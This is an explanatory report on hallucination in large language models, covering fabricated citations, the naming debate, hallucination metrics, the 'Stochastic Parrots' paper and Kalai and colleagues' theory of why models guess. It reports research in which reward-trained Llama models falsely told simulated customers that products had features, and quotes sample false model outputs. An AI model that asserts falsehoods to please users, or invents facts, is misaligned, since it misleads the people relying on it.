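# Hallucination, fabricated citations and misleading fluency in large language models, and whether scale cures them

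## The kinds of error and how they are counted

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents and find references. Some of what the models write is false, but it reads as well as the true parts. A plausible statement by a model that is false, or that its source does not support, is usually called a hallucination. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors argued, in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", that larger models would write more fluently without any better connection to the world. Developers have since built much larger models, and people still disagree about how far size has reduced the errors. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which errors people count and how they count them.

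### How a model writes

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example of a text that begins "The dog barks at the". Both "cat" and "postman" are likely continuations, and either may be picked. The same question can therefore get different answers each time. This basic procedure does not check sentences against the world. The model often produces true sentences because people often wrote them. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" appears in the training text far more often than the same sentence with Berlin.

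The constants in that calculation are the model's parameters, numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model answers. The "8b" in Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, stands for eight billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model used in one of the examples below, has about 600 billion.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth. Many small adjustments to the parameters reduce the average penalty. The result is a base model, which imitates the distribution of its training text and may continue a question with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into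 an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, collect ratings of its answers, and adjust the parameters again to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. When the ratings come from people, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the computation that training consumes. Computation grows roughly with the product of the other two. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text thus costs about as much to train as one with 20 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The two are equal in scale by one meaning of the word and differ by a factor of two by either of the others, so a claim that scale cures some error may hold for text and fail for parameters. (Many recent models also spend computation on intermediate reasoning before they answer. That changes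 no parameters, and it needs separate treatment.)

### What goes wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong answers that language models gave to questions about Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and co-author of the paper. When asked for his birthday and told to respond only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three systems that did not search the web each gave a title that was wrong but plausible for his field. ChatGPT returned "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek returned "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama returned "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games",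 from MIT in 2007. The years were also wrong, as Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001.

The simplest kind of error is a false fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, give the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton and an answer of 28.0 is wrong. Researchers often sort such errors by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the birthdays do. A statement can contradict one and not the other. For example, a model that repeats a popular misconception agrees with much of its training text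 but is still wrong. Kalai and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their proofs by assuming that the training text contains no errors.

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. An example invented for this report is J. Harrow, "Birthdays in Neural Memory", *Journal of Synthetic Recall*, 2019. A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets details wrong, such as dating the Kalai paper to 2023. An unsupported citation gets every detail right, but the work does not contain what it is cited for. Citing the Kalai paper as evidence that the newest models had stopped hallucinating would be an error of this kind, because the paper states that the problem persisted.

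The line between fabrication and corruption is less clear than the definitions suggest. Kalai did write a dissertation, so a lenient checker could count the three invented titles as corruption, while a strict one would count them as fabrication because no dissertation with any of those titles exists. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found the same two patterns when they asked three models with web search for the bibliographic records of 931 existing papers. In some records the author, title and venue were all wrong, so the entry described another work or none. In others a single field, such as a page number, was wrong. A program can find both kinds of error by comparing each field with a publisher's database, but every field of an unsupported citation matches, so a person or another system has to read the cited work to find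 the error.

### The dispute over the name

Hardly anyone defends "hallucination" as an accurate description, but it is practical because people know the word and it conveys that the model has created something. Kalai and colleagues use it while noting that the error differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. The standard complaint comes from psychiatry, where a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models have no sensory experiences.

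Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false details that a patient produces without recognising them as false or intending to deceive. Patients with dementia or brain injuries do this when they reconstruct what they cannot remember from what they know and expect. The term fits better than "hallucination", though Smith and colleagues concede that fewer people know it. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the new name gives researchers a more flexible way to describe and measure inaccurate output, some of which they may be able to use. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), patients and models behave alike in that both fill gaps with something coherent, but the mechanisms differ because a language model has no episodic memory in which gaps could form.

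Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the same word more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and their definition has proved more useful for measurement. They reserve "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws). In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, even when the instructions are identical. Kalai's three birthdays fit this definition well. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group such errors with misconceptions that a model repeats every time, because the causes differ.

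The most combative proposal is "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word in a 1986 essay. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who credits the townspeople with making their town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they did. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT. They argue that developers designed it to produce likely, convincing text, and that it uses the same process whether a sentence turns out true or false. On this view, "hallucination" and "confabulation" wrongly suggest that something unusual happens in the false cases. Their paper distinguishes "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack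 of concern for truth. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because if it has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths.

Fisher accepts the comparison but doubts the argument. Indifference may itself be a state of mind, in which case a mindless machine cannot have it. Even if the mere absence of an attitude is enough, a bullshitter has to say something, and saying something ordinarily takes intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition without mental terms, on which a model bullshits when it answers a question that seeks facts with a factual claim it has not first assessed for truth or falsity. Models can bullshit in this sense, but developers could prevent it by adding such an assessment. She suggests this may already be happening, citing two conversations with ChatGPT about the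 former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave a detailed and cheerful story; a month later it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Because ChatGPT's output is partly random, two answers are weak evidence that anyone had added a check, but Fisher's conceptual point does not depend on them.

The view that models are indifferent to truth also has some experimental support. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure this indifference by comparing what a model asserts to a user with how likely it rates the same statement to be true. They estimate that likelihood by posing the statement as a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of the response. Their index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two measures. A score near 1 means that the model's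 assertions have little correlation with its internal probabilities. When assertions follow those probabilities, the score is near 0 and a falsehood is more like an honest mistake. A systematic liar would also score near 0, because its assertions would track the probabilities in reverse.

Liang and colleagues compared Llama models in a simulated shop before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the product data left open whether an item had the feature a customer wanted, 84.5% of Llama-3-8b's responses after training claimed that it did, up from 20.9% before. When the data showed that the feature was missing, 67.9% still claimed it was there, up from 11.8%. The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues attribute the rise to the models becoming less committed to reporting the truth, with little loss of accuracy in their internal estimates. These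 were small models under a reward that strongly encouraged overselling, and Kalai and colleagues cite other work in which human feedback reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories. Still, the result counts against the view that all output is bullshit to the same degree. If one round of training can move the index by more than a quarter of its range, then indifference as the index measures it depends on how developers train a particular model, much as Fisher supposed.

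Other critics object to the effects of using the word. Routledge (2025), writing about universities in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks the bullshit framing clashes with the consensus on good teaching practice and undermines efforts to reduce the harm that these tools cause. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (2026) rejects all three names, arguing that each implies perception, belief or motive, none of which a language model has. That may well be right, but it leaves the errors without a short name, and "hallucination" has stayed in use. The choice of name matters for counting mainly when it changes which errors are included. For example, a count of confabulations in Farquhar's sense leaves out every error that a model makes consistently.

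### Three measures

Jackson and colleagues sort each response to a factual question into one of four classes. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty about the value is an abstention. The counts give three measures.

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The share answered wrongly is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions.
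- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct, that is, incorrect, partially correct and abstaining ones together.

A hallucination rate of 75% means that a model gave a wrong answer, when it could have abstained, to three quarters of the questions it failed to get right. It does not mean that three quarters of all its answers are false. Three invented models, each with 100 questions and no partially correct answers, show how much the measures can differ.

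| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Share answered wrongly | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| C | 20 | 8 | 72 | 20% | 8% | 10% |

Suppose B is the successor to A. Its accuracy has tripled and it makes fewer false statements, yet its hallucination rate has risen by half, because it fails to get only 40 questions right but answers 30 of those wrongly instead of abstaining. The developer could therefore report an improvement and a critic a deterioration from the same test. C gets no more questions right than A and does better on the other two measures only because it abstains more often.

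The three figures are related, because the share of questions answered wrongly equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively, so they answered about 39% and 49% of all questions wrongly. Someone who already has an answer needs a further figure, the proportion of attempted answers that are wrong, which is two thirds for A, one third for B and 29% for C.

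Jackson and colleagues calculate a single score by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones and expressing the difference as a percentage of all questions. A scores −20, B 30 and C 12. They acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. They chose questions that were difficult for the leading models and instructed every model to answer only when confident, so their rates are not an estimate of how often an assistant errs in everyday use.

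The measured accuracy of citations also depends on the unit counted. Rao and Callison-Burch checked up to nine fields in each generated bibliographic record and found that 83.6% of the fields were correct, but 50.9% of the records had every field correct.

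## What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued about size

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. They argued from other researchers' findings, and did not run an experiment of their own or count any of these errors. By size they meant both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and much of their argument concerns the text. Parameters had grown much faster than text. BERT, a Google model that they date to 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. Switch-C, a Google model from 2021, had 1.6 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes, which is about 4,600 times as many parameters but only 47 times as much text.

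### The argument step by step

Bender and colleagues first point out that even a crawl of the whole web underrepresents some groups, because they drop out at every stage. People in poorer countries are less likely to be online, and among those who are online, some contribute far more than others. Surveys cited in the paper found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and that women and girls made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and the blogs where they write instead have fewer incoming links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Developers then filter the collected text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep pages resembling a reference collection that included pages Reddit users had linked to. For the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, the 745 gigabytes of text behind Switch-C, Google's researchers discarded every page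 containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. The list includes "twink", so the filter would also have removed pages from sites that LGBTQ people built for themselves.

Collecting more text in the same way does not change each group's share of it. If men wrote two thirds of the first 10 gigabytes from a source, they probably wrote about two thirds of the first 1,000. That reasoning seems sound, but the evidence is indirect, because the surveys count users rather than words and Reddit users mostly linked to pages that other people had written. Bender and colleagues also assert, without citing a measurement, that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the data than in the population. The closest evidence is a study by Samuel Gehman and colleagues, who found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in the training data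 of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. A bigger crawl also contains more text from a small group, even if the group's share stays the same. Bender and colleagues do not consider whether a model might benefit from the larger amount.

Training text also goes out of date. Movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people write about events, but a model keeps the older wording until someone retrains it, and the expense discourages retraining. Bender and colleagues call this risk "value-lock".

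Bender and colleagues next discuss "documentation debt", the position of a developer whose dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data contain roughly 95 billion English words, which would take one person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A useful description doesn't require reading all of it, but someone has to know roughly whose writing it contains, and why, before anyone can correct for what is missing.

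Bender and colleagues argue that testing the finished model for bias cannot replace this, because testing will not find everything. The automatic tools that score text for toxicity are unreliable, and one rated sentences as more toxic merely because they mentioned certain identities. Testers also have to know in advance which groups to ask about, and most have started from the categories in American discrimination law. People also disagree about what counts as harms such as sexual harassment, so any automatic test has to be built on one contested definition.

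The claim that large datasets are too big to document afterwards has held up less well. Bender's (2022) lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, cite a study by Jesse Dodge and colleagues that documented the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus after its release. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, also worked on that study. The study left some questions about the corpus unanswered, but it was possible because outsiders could access the text. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's data, which suggests that secrecy is at least as serious an obstacle as size.

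"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a language model has no access to meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the basis for this in 2020, using a thought experiment about an octopus. In their view, a language pairs forms with meanings, and training text supplies only the forms. Bender and colleagues conclude that high scores on tests of language understanding must come from something else. They cite Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, who found that BERT did well on a test of reasoning about arguments by exploiting cues such as the word "not". When Niven and Kao rebalanced the test so that the cues no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

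If the text has no meaning behind it, something must explain why it seems meaningful. The explanation offered is that readers supply the meaning. In conversation, people work out what the other person believes, intends and already knows. They do the same with a writer they have never met, building a rough picture of that person from the words, and they cannot easily stop doing it when the words come from a machine. Coherence, on this account, is "in the eye of the beholder". This is where the famous phrase comes in. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together forms from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

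The last step of the argument concerns what happens when such text circulates. A model picks up associations from its data, including subtle ones, such as the phrase "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men. People publish its output, other people read it, and developers collect it to train later models. Readers assume that somebody is accountable for the text, but nobody is. Simple inaccuracy can also cause harm, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Bender and colleagues treat responsibility for truth as part of the missing accountability. In a footnote, they suggest that one way to tell real communicative intent from mere control over a model's style or topic is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A company could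 accept liability for a model with a trillion parameters or refuse it for a small one, so this accountability depends on institutions rather than on model size.

### The Wagner group example

To illustrate seeming coherence, Bender and colleagues reprint part of a conversation that GPT-3 generated about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The conversation comes from *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), which studied how extremists might use the model. One answer is a fluent, eleven-sentence biography of the group's commander, Dmitry Utkin, and much of it is false. McGuffie and Newhouse describe the whole conversation as "generally correct information". Bender and colleagues call the text coherent and on-topic but do not discuss whether it is true.

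| Claim in GPT-3's answer | What is known |
|---|---|
| Utkin is a former officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence | True |
| Born in 1971 | False: published biographies give 1970 |
| Member of the Russian parliament since 2016 | False: he never sat in it |
| Commanded the "Vostok" unit, which fought in Chechnya in 1994–1996 | False: the Vostok battalion dates from the early 2000s, and Sulim Yamadayev commanded it |
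| Then adviser and later deputy to Ramzan Kadyrov, head of Chechnya | False: Kadyrov was 19 when that war ended and became head of Chechnya only in 2007 |
| Commanded battalions in Chechnya in 2004–2005 and in Abkhazia and South Ossetia in 2008–2009 | Unconfirmed: little about his service is public |
| Led units against Ukrainian government forces from 2014 | Broadly right |

The true and false claims come with the same kind of detail, so readers can't tell them apart by style. Even a reader who knows nothing about Utkin could spot one mistake. In the answer, he commands a battalion in 2008–2009 "during Russia's war with Georgia", but that war lasted only five days, in August 2008.

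Bender and colleagues could therefore have used the example to make a stronger point about readers. Two specialists in extremism judged the conversation sound overall, and four critics of language models printed the biography without mentioning its errors. McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, which rules out a long search for a striking case, but a single output doesn't give an error rate.

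### Three claims about scale

"Stochastic Parrots" makes three separate claims, some better supported than others, though people often cite it for the general view that scale is bad.

"Stochastic Parrots" argues that scale does not cure these faults, because more text from the same sources has the same gaps, and more linguistic form still does not supply meaning. Neither point depends on comparing small models with large ones, and the paper offers no such comparison for them. The argument also doesn't imply that large models perform badly. Bender and colleagues say that Transformers, the type of network behind all these models, had kept improving with more parameters and more data, so higher scores by later models do not by themselves refute it. Success on tests from which researchers had removed misleading cues would be more of a problem, because it would remove the experimental support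 for the paper's claim about meaning and leave only the theoretical argument.

The difference between data size and parameter count matters most for the paper's claim that scale makes some faults worse. Documentation debt grows with the amount of training data, not the number of parameters. T5-11B, an earlier Google model, had 11 billion parameters and Switch-C had 1.6 trillion, but both trained on 745 gigabytes of text, so their developers had the same amount to document. Leakage of private information does depend on the number of parameters. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that an attacker can extract personal details from a model's training data, and can extract more from larger models. This is the only harm for which the paper cites a direct comparison between models of different sizes.

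Convincing fluency is harder to attribute to size. The paper contrasts Transformers, which can stay on topic for paragraphs, with older models that chose each word from the previous five or so, but that difference owes as much to design as to size. The evidence that size worsens bias is weaker still. Bender and colleagues predict that models will "reproduce and even amplify" the biases in their input and cite Gehman and colleagues, who showed that models like GPT-3 can write toxic sentences after harmless prompts. That result doesn't show that the output contains more toxicity than the input, or that larger models are worse.

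The remaining claim is that scale takes too much energy, money and researchers' time. On money, the paper cites Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that a gain of 0.1 points in BLEU, a score for machine translation, cost about $150,000 in computing. But that money paid for an automated search through many possible network designs, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a larger model costs. On researchers' time, the paper reports that about 26% of the papers sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited the BERT paper. It regards much of this work as a diversion from methods that might capture meaning, or that might serve languages without huge amounts of text. That judgment depends on the argument about meaning, and someone who rejects that argument can accept the 26% figure and conclude that the field was working on the right thing.

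### What the paper recommends

The most concrete recommendation in "Stochastic Parrots" is that developers budget for documentation when they plan a dataset and collect only as much text as they can document within that budget. This amounts to an answer to the title's question of whether language models can be too big, since it treats a dataset as too big when its makers can no longer describe it. "Stochastic Parrots" also recommends choosing what goes into a dataset instead of taking everything and removing the worst afterwards.

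"Stochastic Parrots" also recommends that researchers weigh energy and computing costs before starting a project and report them afterwards. They should identify the people a system will affect, including those who never use it, and find out what those people value. Bender and colleagues suggest a "pre-mortem", a business exercise in which a team imagines its project has already failed and works backwards to the causes. They also want the field to put less effort into topping benchmark leaderboards and more into finding out how models achieve their scores.

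"Stochastic Parrots" does not ask for a ban on large models. It concedes that larger models had helped with speech recognition, and so with captions for deaf people, but doubts that they are the only route to better captions. If larger models prove necessary, it suggests watermarks to make synthetic text detectable, and perhaps regulation. It uses its strongest language about systems that imitate people, calling work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", meaning that developers should understand its effects on society well enough to prevent foreseeable harm.

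### What it does not claim

"Stochastic Parrots" comes closest to discussing hallucination in its passages on translations that are fluent but wrong, and on term-paper services whose operators have "no investment in the truth of the generated text". It does not use the word "hallucination" or mention invented citations in its argument. Bender and colleagues did not measure how often models state falsehoods or predict whether the rate would rise or fall with size.

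It is still natural to connect these arguments to hallucination. If a model learns only which words go together, its training gives it no separate way to check a sentence against the world. If readers take fluency as a sign that someone meant the text, a false sentence will look as good to them as a true one. If nobody is responsible for the text, nobody has to catch the error before it spreads. Together these points explain why we would expect models to make fluent errors and people to believe them. They do not imply how common such errors will be, since a model that was wrong once in a thousand answers would fit them as well as one that was wrong half the time. The paper's argument therefore cannot be refuted by a falling error rate or confirmed by a persistent one.

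The paper also predates much of the technology that people now argue about, including ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Bender and colleagues wrote about models that continue a text, before developers routinely trained them to answer questions helpfully, decline to answer or search the web.

### The dispute at Google and the authors since

The paper grew out of private messages on Twitter between Bender, at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics research team. Five of its seven authors worked at Google. According to Bender, Google approved the paper internally before its authors submitted it in October 2020 to FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In late November, Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She objected and asked what was wrong with it. Bender says Google fired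 her on 2 December.

Google described the same events as a resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, though the company required two weeks. He also said it left out relevant research on making models more efficient and reducing bias. The published version does discuss smaller and more efficient models, but it may differ from the one Google reviewed. By Dean's account, Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone it had consulted about the paper, and said she would otherwise agree on a leaving date. Google declined and said it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru replied that she had not resigned. The two accounts agree that she raised the possibility of leaving and that Google set the date.

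FAccT accepted the paper later that December, after anonymous reviewers had finished their main assessments without knowing of the dispute. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru. The company said she had moved confidential files outside its systems. She had been documenting Gebru's treatment. The paper came out in March with four names on it, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and a note explained that an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove their names.

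The authors have stood by their argument since. In her 2022 slides, Bender asked whether companies had cooled the hype about AI and answered, "Of course not". She also asked whether documentation had become more common, and gave a qualified yes. In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, the authors told VentureBeat that the dangers remained. Bender and Gebru have since criticized more than size. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and has served as marketing from the start. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with the journalist Gil Duran (2026), Gebru dismissed predictions of a godlike machine as a story that helps billionaires keep control of the technology.

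Bender has made stronger claims about the models themselves than the paper did. She still uses the parrot "to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding", as she told WHYY in *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*. But in a lecture in November 2025 she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. If she meant that basic text generation includes no step that checks for truth, the remark fits the 2021 argument. Taken literally, it is wrong, because a language model does better on easy questions than on hard ones and a Magic 8 Ball does not. A model will name the capital of France correctly almost every time, whereas DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong in all three attempts.

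## Why training and scoring produce confident falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the source of the birthday and dissertation examples, also contains the most developed theory of why models guess when they do not know. Kalai and three colleagues published it in September 2025; all but Santosh Vempala, of Georgia Tech, worked at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment.

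According to the theory, pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. The theory also holds that post-training could remove many of these falsehoods by teaching the model to abstain, but that developers compare models on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

### From judging statements to writing them

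Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that looks easier than writing, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A program receives a plausible statement, such as a sentence giving someone's birthday, and has to label it as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are drawn at random from all plausible errors.

Any base model can be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise. This works well for spelling, because a model that has learned English gives "Greetings" a much higher probability than "Greatings". But the rule cannot pick out a person's birthday if it wasn't in the model's training data, because the model gives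 all 365 dates about the same probability.

The main theorem links the two tasks. A model that does badly at judging statements in this way must also make errors when it writes:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements in the Is-It-Valid test that the cutoff rule labels wrongly.
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
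- δ concerns the texts above the cutoff. It is the difference, ignoring the sign, between the probability that the model writes one of them and the probability that a piece of training text is one of them.

Suppose the only plausible texts are birthday statements about ten people, and a model has learned the format but none of the dates. There are 10 valid statements and 3,640 errors, and the model gives each a probability of 1/3,650. That is just below the cutoff of 1/3,640, so the rule labels everything an error. It is wrong about all the valid statements, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem then requires an error rate of at least 1 − 10/3,640, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 3,640/3,650, also 99.73%.

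The proof treats the rule's two kinds of mistake separately. When the rule accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Suppose the valid statements that the rule rejects make up a share r of the training text, and therefore r/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model must write texts from below the cutoff with probability at least r − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and none below the cutoff has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

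The result would matter little if δ could be large, but pretraining tends to keep it small. Suppose texts above the cutoff make up 40% of the training text but only 30% of what the model writes, so that δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of all those texts by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the others to compensate, would then reduce the average pretraining penalty at a rate of exactly δ. Training keeps making adjustments that reduce the penalty, so if the network is flexible enough to make this one, training should stop only when δ is close to zero. This fits OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

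### Facts that appear only once

In their 2024 paper "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala proved a result about arbitrary facts, but only for a model that takes no prompts and never abstains. The later versions of the result allow prompts and abstention. In them, birthdays are assumed to be random, so nothing else about a person helps predict the date.

The proof first requires an estimate of how often a model will encounter a person whose birthday was not in its training text. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If only one statement in the training text gives a person's birthday, that statement would have been new to a model trained on the rest. The share of such statements therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will concern someone new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate,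 or sr.

If each statement concerns a certain person with probability p, that person adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the expected singleton rate in N statements. The chance that the person is absent from all N statements but appears in the next one is p(1 − p)^N. These differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for anyone obscure. Summed over the whole population, the two differ by at most 1/N.

The training text contains no information about the birthdays it leaves out, so we can imagine that someone chooses those dates at random after training has finished. If the cutoff rule accepts a tenth of the dates for such a person, it wrongly accepts a tenth of the errors and has a nine-tenths chance of rejecting the right date. Since errors and valid statements each make up half of the test, the rule is wrong half the time on average, and the same is true for any other fraction. This makes err_iiv at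 least about sr/2. The main theorem doubles it, which gives:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is the number of valid responses, which are the right date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance, so that the inequality holds with at least 99% probability.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them about people mentioned only once. Then 2/364 is about 0.005 and the allowance for chance is about 0.015, which leaves 0.18 before subtracting δ. A well-calibrated base model would therefore give a false date in at least 18% of its responses, if people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text. With only 10,000 statements, the allowance for chance is 0.90, so the bound is negative and uninformative. At a singleton rate of 20%, the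 bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 statements.

The bound is close to the best possible for calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has read, picks random dates for everyone else, and abstains as often as the training text does. In the example with 100 million statements, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, and it can be very different from the share of people who are mentioned only once. In the example, 20 million statements concern people mentioned once. If the other 80 million concern 2 million celebrities, with 40 statements each, then 91% of the people in the data are mentioned only once, although the singleton rate is 20%.

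The result does not depend on the number of parameters, because the proof covers any method of learning from the same N statements. Even a model with a trillion parameters cannot work out a random date it has never read. More training text helps if it repeats facts that were rare, but it can also add new rare facts. If another 100 million statements each introduced a new person, the singleton rate would rise from 20% to 60%. By contrast, the capitals of countries appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns have since tested the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely support it.

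### Errors that are not about rare facts

The singleton rate does not explain invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and other people cite it, so most references should appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not contradict their theorem, which gives only a minimum. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

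Unreliable storage belongs to a wider class of errors caused by using a model unsuited to its task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" or "He" appears earlier than the two words it uses. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A better design does help in such cases. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D.

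Errors in the training text, such as popular misconceptions, are another cause. Models can also err when a question differs from anything in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model trained mostly on versions of the puzzle with bricks instead of lead should answer correctly, but one trained on few such puzzles may wrongly answer "lead".

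Some questions are too hard for any computer, such as how to decrypt a message without the key. No efficient method can tell the right decryption from a wrong one much better than chance, so err_iiv is close to 1/2. The theorem then implies that a calibrated model will answer almost every such question wrongly, even if its training text is perfect and unlimited in size.

### Whether error is inevitable

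Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable in language models, though some researchers have concluded that it is. They give the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program would never state a falsehood if it returned stored answers, worked out sums such as 3 + 8, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

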